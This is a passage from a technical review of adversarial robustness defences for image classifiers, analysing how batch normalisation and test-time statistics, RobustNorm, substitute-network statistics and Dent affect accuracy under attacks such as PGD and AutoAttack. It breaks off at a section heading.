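φ̂(x) = (1/N)·Σ Aᵢ(φ(gᵢ(x))), with N = (2d + 1)².

Here gᵢ is a shift and Aᵢ is the realignment. Clean content should line up after realignment, while the attacker's pattern, which depends on exact pixel positions, should affect each copy differently. If those effects were uncorrelated, averaging would reduce their typical size by a factor of √N, or 7 for the 49 copies at d = 3. Lao and colleagues measured the effects' average correlation in a vision transformer under an adaptive attack. It ranged from 0.09 in the first layer to 0.41 deeper in the network, and was 0.36 at the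 last layer. For 49 effects of equal length with a correlation of 0.36, averaging leaves about 61% of their size, compared with 14% if they were uncorrelated.

The defence still did better than the others on CIFAR-10. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell from 85.02% to 84.93%. An attacker who differentiated through every shifted copy reduced accuracy to 50.95% under the worst of several attacks, compared with 45.90% for the static network. Lao and colleagues report no AutoAttack result for this attacker. In their ordinary AutoAttack test, accuracy was 49.78%, compared with 44.11% for the static network, so the gain is at most about 5.7 points.

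The method needs 9 forward passes at d = 1 and 49 at d = 3. They can run in parallel, and on a ResNet-50 the time per image rose only from 0.095 to 0.158 seconds at d = 3. Lao and colleagues count the extra resources an attacker needs as a further protection, because an adaptive attack on one ImageNet-sized image used 10.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.35. But an attacker can avoid most of the extra memory use by backpropagating through the copies one at a time, though this takes longer.

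### How much comes from the adversarially trained base

Robust Feature Inference allows the most direct comparison, because Singh and colleagues also applied it to a ResNet-18 with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the projection raised this network's robust accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 from 1.02% to 4.35%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 95.28% to 88.53%. The same architecture reached 42.20% robust accuracy with PGD adversarial training, and the projection added 1.09 points. The larger effect on the ordinary network fits the conjecture that adversarial training already removes the tilt of the class boundary.

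In Subspace Defense, the projection contributes more. On IMDB under TextFooler, the method scored 45.5% without adversarial examples in training, compared with 5.3% for ordinary training. Adversarial training without the projection scored 34.7%, and the two together scored 78.6%. BERT adapted to the projection during training, which is an advantage that a test-time correction lacks.

The latent ensemble also gave large gains without adversarial training. It raised the accuracy of an MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions, from 0.03% to 65.38% under PGD at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. With the same defence, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored only 53.58% when the PGD attacker accounted for the shifts, so the MLP-Mixer figure probably comes from an attack that ignored the shifts.

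For image classifiers, better training has so far improved robustness much more than any of these corrections. Carmon's and Wang's CIFAR-10 networks are both WideResNet-28-10s, but Wang and colleagues trained theirs with synthetic images from a diffusion model. Without any projection, Wang's network scores 67.31% under AutoAttack, almost eight points above Carmon's 59.53%.

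## Batch normalisation with fixed statistics as a source of vulnerability

Batch normalisation is a well-studied example of how a network's architecture affects its robustness. At inference, it divides each feature by a stored standard deviation, which magnifies features that hardly varied on the training data. Projection instead shrinks or discards the directions in which clean activations hardly vary.

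In the earlier example of three features with variances of 9, 1 and 0.04, the standard deviations are 3, 1 and 0.2. Without the learned scale γ, batch normalisation multiplies these features by 1/3, 1 and 5. If an attack moves each feature by 0.1, the next layer receives changes of about 0.03, 0.1 and 0.5. A Gaussian denoiser built for noise of variance 1 would multiply the same features by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.04.

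The magnification alone doesn't make a network vulnerable, because the next layer's weights can undo it. With fixed statistics, a batch normalisation layer is only a constant scaling and shift, so an engineer can merge it into the layer before it without changing the network's outputs. The merged network contains no batch normalisation and is just as easy to attack. Any harm must therefore come from training, where batch normalisation influences which weights the network learns. To measure that harm, researchers train the same network with and without batch normalisation.

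### Matched networks

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, ran this comparison with ordinary training. They mostly used VGG networks, a plain convolutional design that was developed independently of batch normalisation and trains without it. They tested the networks with 20-step PGD attacks and, separately, with Gaussian noise. PGD's ℓ∞ limit was 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet, with pixel values scaled to unit variance. On CIFAR-10, 0.03 is roughly 2/255 in the usual units.

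The table lists accuracy without batch normalisation first, then with it. The ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracies. The MNIST network is small and fully connected, and Galloway and colleagues attacked it with 100 steps and a limit of 0.1.

| Dataset and network | Clean | Noise | PGD, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | 92.6% → 94.5% | 83.6% → 78.1% | 27.1% → 10% | 22.0% → 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 79% → 73% | 52.9% → 35.7% | 65.6% → 59.7% |
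| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.6% → 95.9% | 69% → 58% | 20.3% → 14.9% | 9.4% → 8.3% |
| ImageNet, VGG-11 | 88.6% → 89.8% | 49.2% → 50.0% | 37.1% → 26.1% | – |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 90.4% → 91.5% | 60.7% → 65.4% | 32.8% → 22.0% | – |
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.0% → 97.9% | 93.0% → 76.6% | 66.7% → 22.9% | – |

Batch normalisation lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attack in every row of the table, usually by ten percentage points or more, while raising clean accuracy by at most two. The smallest drop, on the WideResNet, may be an underestimate because the comparison network kept one batch normalisation layer before its classifier.

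The ℓ2 result for VGG8 on CIFAR-10 is unreliable. Galloway and colleagues set the ℓ2 limit so high that it permits every change the ℓ∞ limit permits, so a thorough ℓ2 attack would have left accuracy no higher than 52.9% and 35.7%.

Batch normalisation also lowered VGG8's accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by 15 points on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, so the loss did not depend on the particular test images. A higher learning rate did not help either, although batch normalisation is supposed to make higher rates possible. With ten times the initial rate and longer training, VGG8 with batch normalisation reached 40.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 55.6% for the network without it.

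The results are more mixed under random corruption. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test images. Batch normalisation made every network less accurate on all four kinds of noise, and it cut VGG13's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 64.5% to 43.6%. But averaged over all 19 kinds, it raised the error by only 1.6 to 2.0 points, and it improved the WideResNet's accuracy under altered contrast by 4.9 points. On ImageNet, batch normalisation left accuracy under noise about the same or improved it.

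Because of this discrepancy, Galloway and colleagues checked whether the ImageNet networks without batch normalisation merely had less useful gradients. Attacks made on the normalised VGG-11 left the unnormalised version with 58.8% top-1 accuracy, while attacks made on the unnormalised version left the normalised one with 42.4%. They concluded that gradients were not the explanation. But the two tests used different source networks as well as different targets, and Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, later found that attacks made on unnormalised networks generally transfer better.

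It's fairer to compare two targets under the same attack. Attacks from the unnormalised VGG-11 reduced VGG-13's accuracy to 37.8% without batch normalisation and 42.9% with it. Attacks from the normalised VGG-11 reduced it to 58.2% without and 45.0% with. An attacker who could choose between the two sources would bring the unnormalised VGG-13 to a lower accuracy than the normalised one, so the transfer test doesn't confirm the ImageNet result. Benz and colleagues provide better support for that result, because they found the same loss of robustness with direct attacks on four other pairs of ImageNet networks. For a ResNet-50, batch normalisation raised clean accuracy from 71.6% to 76.5% and lowered accuracy under an ℓ2 attack from 28.0% to 19.5%.

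### Weight decay and the size of the image

Earlier theory had predicted that networks become easier to attack as images get larger, with the damage growing in proportion to √d for an image of d values. The experiments supporting that prediction used batch normalisation. Galloway and colleagues tested whether the relationship holds without batch normalisation, using MNIST images enlarged from 28 pixels wide to 56, 84 and 112.

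The images were enlarged by copying pixels, which adds no information. Doubling the width and height turns each pixel into four identical ones, so a linear classifier could divide every weight by four and keep both its answers and its robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Larger images therefore don't have to make a classifier more vulnerable, but training may still fail to find the robust weights.

Weight decay helps training find boundaries further from the training images by penalising large weights. A linear classifier's score equals the length of its weight vector times the input's signed distance from the boundary. When the weight vector is long, an image barely on the correct side already has a low loss, so further training does little to move the boundary away from it. A shorter weight vector keeps the loss sensitive to the distance.

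A linear classifier trained without weight decay scored 53.9% under FGSM on the original images, and about a tenth of that on images four times as wide. With weight decay adjusted to the image size, it did as well on the largest images as on the original ones and lost about 1% of its clean accuracy.

Galloway and colleagues then used a network with two hidden layers, one of which could have batch normalisation. Its accuracies under the iterative attack were:

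| Image width | Weight decay | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | No | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| 56 | No | 53.2% | 8.6% |
| 84 | No | 47.6% | 6.1% |
| 56 | Yes | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | Yes | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Weight decay made both networks more robust and nearly removed the effect of image size, but batch normalisation still lowered accuracy under attack by more than 20 points. Weight decay also reduced clean accuracy more when combined with batch normalisation. At an image width of 84, clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 93.3% with batch normalisation and only to 97.0% without it. Ioffe and Szegedy had suggested reducing other regularisation when using batch normalisation. In this experiment, adding batch normalisation and removing weight decay together reduced accuracy under attack from 87.9% to 8.6% at an image width of 56.

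### Exploding gradients and the Lipschitz constant

Why would batch normalisation lead training to more vulnerable weights? One explanation is that it makes the network's output more sensitive to small changes in the input. The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest K for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ K·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

If the top class's score exceeds another's by m at an image, and this difference F has Lipschitz constant K, no change to the image shorter than m/K can close the gap. A large K doesn't prove that the image is easy to attack. Doubling every score doubles both K and m, which leaves m/K unchanged, and the pair of inputs that determines K may look nothing like real images.

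For a chain of layers, K is at most the product of the layers' constants. With fixed statistics, a batch normalisation layer's constant is the largest value of |γ|/√(σ² + c) among its features, so a small stored variance σ² makes the constant large.

Batch normalisation can undo limits placed on other layers. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes experiments that cap how far each convolutional layer can stretch its input. If the cap halves a layer's output, it also halves the standard deviation that batch normalisation then divides by, so the output returns to its former size. This compensation occurred in the trained networks. Removing batch normalisation made them more robust, but noticeably reduced test accuracy and made training harder.

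*A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect high sensitivity. In wide, fully connected networks with random initial weights, batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth, whatever the activation function. Galloway and colleagues consider their results consistent with this. But the theory describes networks before training, and the mean field paper also reports that the range of gradient sizes shrinks dramatically after one training step.

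In the matched networks, the loss did not grow with depth. On CIFAR-10, in the longer training runs, the loss from batch normalisation was 15.0 points with 8 layers, 9.9 with 11 and 11.8 with 13. On ImageNet, it stayed between 8.5 and 11.0 points from 11 layers to 19. On MNIST, a single normalised layer was enough to cause a loss of 44 points, which exponential growth across many layers cannot explain.

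Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that the growth can be exponential even when no other part of the network stretches anything. Their networks alternate orthogonal matrices with batch normalisation and have no nonlinear activation functions. For every depth D, they show that some choice of matrices gives

K ≥ C·e^(aD),

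where C and a are positive constants that don't depend on D.

The proof treats a batch as a matrix with one row per input and one column per feature. It compares two nearly identical batches. In the first, some weighted combination of the features is zero for every input, so the matrix is rank-deficient. In the second, that combination is tiny but not zero. Each layer rotates the features and rescales every column to length one, and well-chosen rotations make the tiny combination grow. If it doubled at each layer, a combination of size one millionth would grow to about one after 20 layers. In the first batch the combination stays at zero, so the two batches' outputs end up far apart. A linear classifier on top can then give the two batches different answers, each by a clear margin.

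This proof uses batch statistics, but a short calculation extends it to fixed statistics. Suppose the network stores the scales it computed for the second batch. The network is then a fixed linear map that still enlarges the tiny combination to full size, so its Lipschitz constant is also exponentially large.

The theorem concerns the worst case. When Soleymani and colleagues built such networks with two features, the specially constructed pairs separated exponentially, while randomly chosen nearby pairs hardly separated. They searched for matrices that would produce the effect, so the experiment does not estimate how often ordinary training would produce it.

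They also derived a prediction that noise adding new directions to an image should harm trained networks more than equally strong noise within its existing directions, because photographs and handwritten digits are close to low-rank when treated as matrices of pixels. A normalised ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST matched this prediction. The link to the theorem is loose, though, because the theorem concerns the rank of a whole batch and the experiment concerns the rank of one image. Noise that shifted whole rows or columns of pixels also did early damage, even though it often left the measured rank unchanged or lowered it.

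Soleymani and colleagues trained matched networks with and without batch normalisation on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. As noise increased, the normalised networks often stayed accurate at first and then failed abruptly, most clearly on MNIST, while the others generally declined more gradually. This agrees with Galloway and colleagues' finding that batch normalisation made networks less robust to noise on small datasets. But Soleymani and colleagues used random noise, so their test doesn't measure resistance to an attacker.

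### Useful but fragile features

Benz and colleagues attribute the harm to what the network learns rather than to how much its layers stretch their inputs. Following earlier work, they define a feature f as any function from images to numbers. With labels y of +1 and −1, f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over the data. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image, and fragile otherwise. The third feature in the example above is fragile under a large enough attack. It improves clean accuracy a little, but it varies so little that an attacker can easily reverse it.

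Benz and colleagues propose that batch normalisation helps networks exploit fragile features during training, which would explain why clean accuracy rises while robustness falls. To test this, they built a version of CIFAR-10 in which each image had robust features of one class and fragile features of another, added as a faint adversarial pattern.

A ResNet-18 with batch normalisation first learned the robust features, reaching about 80% agreement with them within a few epochs, but by the end of training it followed the fragile features more often than the robust ones. Without batch normalisation, the network followed the robust features throughout. On a dataset with only fragile features, the network without batch normalisation never did better than chance, while the network with it began to learn after about 25 epochs.

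These experiments are the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, because they change the features while keeping the architecture fixed. They don't show why batch normalisation has this effect. Fragile features may be harder to learn, and batch normalisation makes many hard training problems easier. Benz and colleagues accept that the two questions are closely related.

If this explanation is right, batch normalisation should also do no harm in adversarial training when every training image is an attacked one, because fragile features no longer help. Consistent with this, Benz and colleagues found that its effect on robust accuracy disappeared when they adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

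### Adversarial training on clean and attacked images

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that including clean images in adversarial training lowered robustness. They trained ResNet-152 models on ImageNet with ε = 16/255 and tested them with 2,000 steps of PGD toward a randomly chosen wrong class. Robust accuracy was 20.9% after training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, compared with 39.2% after training on attacked images alone.

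Xie and Yuille suggest that clean and attacked images come from two different distributions, so one mean and one variance per feature fit neither well. They gave the network separate batch normalisation layers for each kind of image, shared all the other weights, and trained it on both kinds. The network reached 38.3% robust accuracy when it used the layers for attacked images at inference. It reached 79.3% clean accuracy with the layers for clean images, compared with 64.4% with the layers for attacked images. A defender cannot have both the 79.3% clean accuracy and the 38.3% robust accuracy, because nobody knows at inference whether an image has been attacked.

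The set used for attacked images had larger stored means and variances. But each set also had its own learned scale γ and offset β, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, 2024) separates the two and concludes that the scales and offsets matter more than the statistics. It also finds that the gap between clean and attacked images is not very large.

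Xie and Yuille also replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from groups of features within one image. This network used the same scales and offsets for clean and attacked images, yet it reached 39.0% robust accuracy and 67.5% clean accuracy. Some architectures therefore do not need separate scales and offsets, which complicates both accounts.

Batch normalisation can even help when a network is trained only on attacked images. Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, trained a convolutional network this way on CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation raised its clean accuracy from 65.1% to 75.5%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 from 34.5% to 39.4%. They attribute these gains to more stable training. The next table gives their results for a ResNet-18 at ε = 16/255, with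 the results for the network without batch normalisation listed first.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 55.8% → 66.4% | 21.3% → 24.3% |
| TRADES, which uses both kinds | 67.3% → 70.4% | 17.3% → 17.2% |
| Equal weight on both kinds | 81.1% → 51.3% | 16.5% → 12.5% |

The last row is consistent with Xie and Yuille's claim that batch normalisation handles mixed training badly. They found no such problem on ImageNet at ε = 8/255, and they cite other groups' success with mixed training on CIFAR-10, so the harm probably depends on the size of the attack. The first row differs from the result of Benz and colleagues, who found no effect, although neither study found harm. Sridhar and colleagues saw larger gains on harder training problems, which may explain the difference.

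Engineers can also remove batch normalisation layers altogether, as Wang and colleagues did in 2022. Vlaar (2025) cites their work as evidence that removal can improve adversarial training. Vlaar and Noam Zeise then studied the layers by adversarially training only part of a network. Batch normalisation typically accounts for less than 0.2% of a model's trainable parameters, but Zeise and Vlaar report in a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper that these layers have an "outsized effect" on robustness.

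Batch normalisation layers hold a small share of the parameters, but they can have a large effect because each scale multiplies an entire channel. Xie and Yuille had already taken a network trained on attacked images and retrained only its batch normalisation layers on clean ones, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. But when they retrained those layers of an ordinary network on attacked images, robust accuracy stayed at 0%, so in their networks the convolutional filters had to be robust first.

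### Stored statistics, and networks that store none

A third explanation is that the fixed statistics themselves make the network vulnerable. An attack shifts the activations, so the stored means and variances no longer match what reaches the layer. *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* reports such shifts across several architectures and datasets, and proposes a replacement layer called RobustNorm. Xie and Yuille measured different statistics for clean and attacked images, which also fits this explanation. But a successful attack has to change the activations of any network, normalised or not, so finding a shift doesn't show that the outdated statistics caused the error.

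Layers that normalise each input separately have no stored statistics to go out of date, which makes them a useful comparison with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, computes one mean and variance over all the features of an input. Instance normalisation computes them for each channel of an image, and group normalisation for each group of channels. Benz and colleagues trained the same networks with each type. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 0.25.

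| Dataset and network | None | Batch | Instance | Layer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95.8% / 62.2% | 96.4% / 52.9% | 96.6% / 47.4% | 96.2% / 59.6% | 96.2% / 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 91.9% / 34.0% | 93.7% / 28.6% | 90.7% / 13.4% | 92.5% / 28.9% | 92.8% / 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.2% / 29.2% | 95.6% / 9.2% | 93.4% / 10.8% | 90.4% / 7.2% | 92.6% / 6.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 71.6% / 28.0% | 76.5% / 19.5% | 68.0% / 13.7% | 71.1% / 17.4% | 74.7% / 20.3% |

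Every type of normalisation lowered robustness, both here and in the three other pairings of network and dataset tested. Outdated statistics therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though they may add to the harm from batch normalisation. The fragile-feature explanation applies to all four types, but it does not easily account for the results of the two ResNet-50s in the table. Layer normalisation lowered their accuracy on both clean and adversarial inputs, so they became less robust without gaining useful features overall.

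The theorem on Lipschitz growth does not carry over so easily to networks in which each layer rescales every input to length one. If the matrices are orthogonal and there are no nonlinear functions, as the theorem assumes, only the first layer's rescaling has any effect, because the later matrices preserve length. The Lipschitz constant therefore does not grow with depth. Real transformers have other weights and nonlinear functions, so they could still become very sensitive, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

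There is less direct evidence for transformers. In *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks*, Ghose, Gupta and colleagues found that one weakness linked to batch normalisation shrinks when the batch normalisation layers are removed, but also appears in vision transformers with layer normalisation. The networks in the table are convolutional, and Benz and colleagues trained them in the ordinary way and attacked them with small perturbations. In Xie and Yuille's experiment with adversarial training, group normalisation did not cause harm comparable to that of batch normalisation. Researchers can isolate the role of batch normalisation's stored statistics by keeping a trained network's weights and switching it from fixed to batch statistics at inference.

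## Normalising with the statistics of the test batch

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, replaced the fixed statistics in trained networks with batch statistics. If outdated statistics cause the loss of accuracy, as *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* also proposes, then statistics computed from the attacked images should restore much of it.

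### How a batch mean removes a shared shift

Suppose one channel takes the values −1, 0 and 1 on three clean images, its stored mean is 0, and an attack adds 2 to the channel in every image. Subtracting the stored mean leaves 1, 2 and 3, but subtracting the batch mean of 2 restores the clean values. If the attack also doubled the spread of the values, dividing by the batch standard deviation would undo that too.

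More generally, let the attack add aᵢ to the channel's value hᵢ in image i, and write h̄ and ā for the averages over the batch. Centring then gives

(hᵢ + aᵢ) − (h̄ + ā) = (hᵢ − h̄) + (aᵢ − ā).

Centring removes the shared part ā, but each image keeps its own deviation aᵢ − ā. For example, four images might have clean values of −1, 1, −1 and 1, and an attack might add 2 to the first two and subtract 2 from the others. The values become 1, 3, −3 and −1. Their mean is still zero, so centring changes nothing. Dividing by the new standard deviation of 2.24 gives 0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and −0.45, and the first and last images still have the wrong sign.

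Awais and colleagues found that an attack's effects are partly shared across images, even though it often pushes them in different directions. The same attack may make a classifier label a horse as a dog and a dog as a cat. But when they passed attacked CIFAR-10 images through a ResNet-20, the channels whose statistics were wrong in one batch tended to be wrong in a similar way in other batches, though by varying amounts.

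Recentring and projection both return activations to a familiar region. Projection corrects each input separately, along directions that can combine many channels. Normalising with batch statistics corrects only the mean and scale of each channel, not how the channels vary together. Suppose two channels are equal for every clean image, so the manifold is the line h₁ = h₂. An attack that adds (1, −1) to the activations of half the images and (−1, 1) to the rest leaves both batch means unchanged, so recentring does not remove it, but projection onto the line does. An attack that adds (2, 2) to the activations of every image moves them along the line, so recentring removes it but projection does not.

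### The switch from fixed to batch statistics

Awais and colleagues used batches of 128 images, the same size as in training, and attacked every image in each batch. They tested a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a ResNet-20 on four smaller datasets. The table lists accuracy with fixed statistics first, then with batch statistics. The CW attack trades off the size of the change against its effect, so the stated ε does not apply to it.

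| Dataset | ε | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.2% → 99.1% | 59.6% → 91.7% | 7.7% → 69.3% | 6.9% → 46.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 93.7% → 93.6% | 41.7% → 73.8% | 1.5% → 32.3% | 2.2% → 25.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 92.1% → 87.2% | 48.3% → 67.3% | 23.1% → 46.6% | 23.7% → 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 68.9% → 58.7% | 20.2% → 31.3% | 7.3% → 18.5% | 8.8% → 29.0% |
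| ImageNet | 0.008 | 62.7% → 63.5% | 12.5% → 29.2% | 4.4% → 19.0% | 3.4% → 21.0% |

The switch raised accuracy by similar amounts under two other iterative attacks. On CIFAR-10, it also raised accuracy under PGD from 29.1% to 55.1% for a ResNet-50, but only from 53.7% to 57.6% for a VGG16. Clean accuracy fell by several points on CIFAR-10 and by ten on CIFAR-100, because a mean over 128 images is a noisier estimate than one averaged over all of training.

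Awais and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability due to batch normalisation disappears. This is true in the sense that a ResNet-20 using batch statistics scored 46.6% under PGD on CIFAR-10, well above the 29.0% of one without any normalisation. But the attack still cut the accuracy of the network using batch statistics almost in half, from 87.2%.

The paper reports two further results in support. Under PGD, batch normalisation scored 23.8%, while layer normalisation, which stores no statistics, scored 30.1%. Fixup, a way of choosing starting weights so that a residual network trains without normalisation, scored 39.0%. Under CW, however, Fixup scored 17.9% and batch normalisation 23.7%, which contradicts the paper's statement that the alternatives always did better. The larger comparison by Benz and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for layer normalisation.

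The second result concerns adversarial training, where the stored statistics come partly from attacked images and so should be more accurate under attack. As expected, switching to batch statistics helped less. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by a relative 102% after ordinary training and 31% after adversarial training. However, the same absolute improvement is a smaller relative gain for a network that starts with higher robust accuracy.

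### Which statistics the attacker used

The paper does not state whether the attacks on the batch-statistics networks used fixed or batch statistics. If they used fixed statistics, they were only transfer attacks.

In the three-image example, an attacker who computes gradients with fixed statistics may find that adding 2 to the channel lowers every correct score, and use the whole perturbation budget on that shift. A model that normalises with batch statistics then looks robust because it cancels the shift. If the attacker instead differentiates through the batch mean, the gradient accounts for this cancellation and points only toward changes that differ between images, which the batch mean can't remove.

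In *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) tested batch statistics against an attack that did run through the model using them. The test was part of their measurement of the separate components of Dent, a defence that also adjusts the learned scales and offsets at inference. On a ResNet-26 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, batch statistics alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 8.8% to 11.7% at ε = 1.5/255, and from 9.2% to 11.2% under an ℓ2 attack. On an adversarially trained network, batch statistics lowered accuracy from 43.8% to 41.8% at ε = 8/255, and from 47.3% to 44.1% under an ℓ2 attack.

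A gain of three points is far smaller than the 23.5 points that Awais and colleagues found on the same dataset. The networks and attack sizes differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that a mismatch produced the larger gain. Wang and colleagues do show that a mismatch can have a large effect. With the full Dent defence, their ordinarily trained network scored 82.5% on attacks computed on the static model and 21.2% on attacks computed through Dent.

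The attacks by Awais and colleagues also seem to have been weak. Their PGD attack used ε = 0.02, which is about 5/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1, and left a ResNet-20 that normalised with fixed statistics at 23.1% accuracy. In the closed-loop control experiments, 20 steps of PGD at only 2/255 reduced an ordinarily trained ResNet-20 to 0% accuracy. The evidence therefore supports at most a small role for outdated statistics.

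### RobustNorm

Batch statistics become unreliable when the test batch is small. Awais and colleagues designed RobustNorm to depend on them less. It replaces the standard deviation with a power of the range:

y = (x − μ)/rᵖ, with r = (largest value in the batch) − (smallest value).

Dividing by the full range made training difficult at first, so they added the exponent p. They set it to 0.2, which trained fastest, although other values gave better robustness.

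Because its exponent is small, RobustNorm does little to equalise the channels' ranges. If one channel has 15 times the range of another, RobustNorm only reduces the ratio to 15^0.8, or about 9. It therefore magnifies narrow channels, and any fragile features in them, much less than batch normalisation does, though the learned scales can still magnify them to the same extent.

In the next table, the middle column uses the batch mean and the last column uses the stored mean. All figures are accuracies under PGD.

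| Dataset and network | Batch normalisation | RobustNorm | RobustNorm, stored mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-38 | 20.8% | 72.3% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 26.3% | 67.5% | 72.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 62.8% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 51.5% | 79.3% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 4.4% | 20.5% | 18.7% |

On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 62.9% with batch normalisation, 61.6% with RobustNorm and 61.8% with the stored-mean version.

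The last column is hard to reconcile with the original hypothesis. Networks that used a stored mean, which leaves a shared shift in place, were about as robust as those that recentred each batch, so most of the gain did not come from the batch mean. It could have come from the range, the different weights that training with RobustNorm produces, or attacks that worked badly on the new layer. Awais and colleagues again do not specify which statistics the attacks used, and they ran no gradient-free attacks, which could have exposed a failure of the gradient-based ones.

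RobustNorm also adds little on ImageNet beyond the gain from simply switching to batch statistics. With that switch alone, ordinary batch normalisation had already scored 19.0% under PGD, with 63.5% clean accuracy and no retraining.

### Clean statistics from a second network

Attacked images supply attacked statistics, so a defender might prefer to get them from elsewhere. Lo and Patel (2024), in *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, run each input through two networks side by side. The target network does the classification. The substitute network, trained earlier on a different and larger dataset and then frozen, supplies the statistics. If z_t and z_s are the features from the target and the substitute, the new layer computes

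z′ = γ_s · [σ(z_s) · (z_t − μ(z_t))/σ(z_t) + μ(z_s)] + β_s.

The inner fraction removes the target's mean and scale, and the rest of the bracket replaces them with the substitute's. A small learned layer computes γ_s and β_s from z_s. For example, target values of 3, 5 and 7 normalise to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the substitute's mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5, these become 0.39, 1 and 1.61. Adding 2 to all three target values would not change the result, but adding 0.2 to the substitute's mean would add 0.2 to every value in the bracket.

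Lo and Patel put one such layer after each block of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet as the substitute. Neither network had adversarial training. The system scored 87.5% on clean images and 31.5% under PGD at ε = 8/255. An ordinary network scored 93.4% and 0.0%, and an adversarially trained one scored 83.3% and 51.6%. Each training step took a quarter of the computation of a step of adversarial training, but inference requires running both networks.

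They also tested videos of human actions from the UCF-101 dataset:

| Network | Clean | PGD, ε = 1/255 | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| OUDefend, adversarially trained | 62.0% | 58.6% | 13.6% |
| Substitute statistics | 68.3% | 43.4% | 24.4% |

The patch attack changes a rectangle that covers 10% of the frame. OUDefend was trained only against PGD, which probably explains why it did worse against patches. The substitute statistics reduced clean accuracy on these videos by almost 25 points.

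Lo and Patel computed their attacks on the entire framework, so the attacker and the defended model used the same statistics. They expect the substitute's statistics to stay fairly clean because the attack concentrates on the target network. But gradients flow through both networks, so a thorough attack could also disturb the substitute. Their attack took only five steps, half the number that adversarial training usually uses for each training image, and they did not run AutoAttack. The 31.5% could therefore be much too high, and even if it is accurate, it is 20 points below adversarial training.

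### Dent: adjusting the layers until the network is confident

Dent, short for defensive entropy minimisation, goes beyond recomputing the means and variances. It also trains the scales γ and offsets β of the batch normalisation layers on the test images. Without labels, it cannot minimise a classification loss, so it minimises the entropy of the predicted class probabilities,

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c.

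Entropy is low when the network is confident. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 have 0.33. Wang and colleagues argue that higher confidence moves predictions away from the decision boundary, which an attack tries to cross. But if the attack has already given the wrong class a probability of 0.6, minimising entropy favours raising it to 0.9.

The basic version makes 30 updates to a single set of scales and offsets for each batch of 128 images, then resets them before the next batch. Dent+ gives each image its own scales and offsets and needs only six updates. It also adds a term that spreads the batch's predictions over the classes. If an attack has pushed too many images into "dog", this term favours moving some of them out, which entropy alone would not do. For networks without adversarial training, Dent can also blur the image by an adjustable amount.

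Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack through Dent on published CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. For Carmon's network, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 74.7% with Dent and 82.3% with Dent+. For a network by Ding and colleagues, it rose from 41.4% to 47.6% with Dent and 64.4% with Dent+. A single update takes 3.6 times as many operations as the static model, and ten updates take about 26 times as many.

They emphasise that the defender moves last. The attacker computes a gradient for one version of the model, changes the images, and then faces a new version that has adapted to the change, so the gradient is always out of date. They say this differs from obfuscated gradients because the updates are deterministic and differentiable. But an out-of-date gradient can still mislead an attack, in which case a high score is weak evidence of robustness.

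### Attacks designed for defences that learn from the test batch

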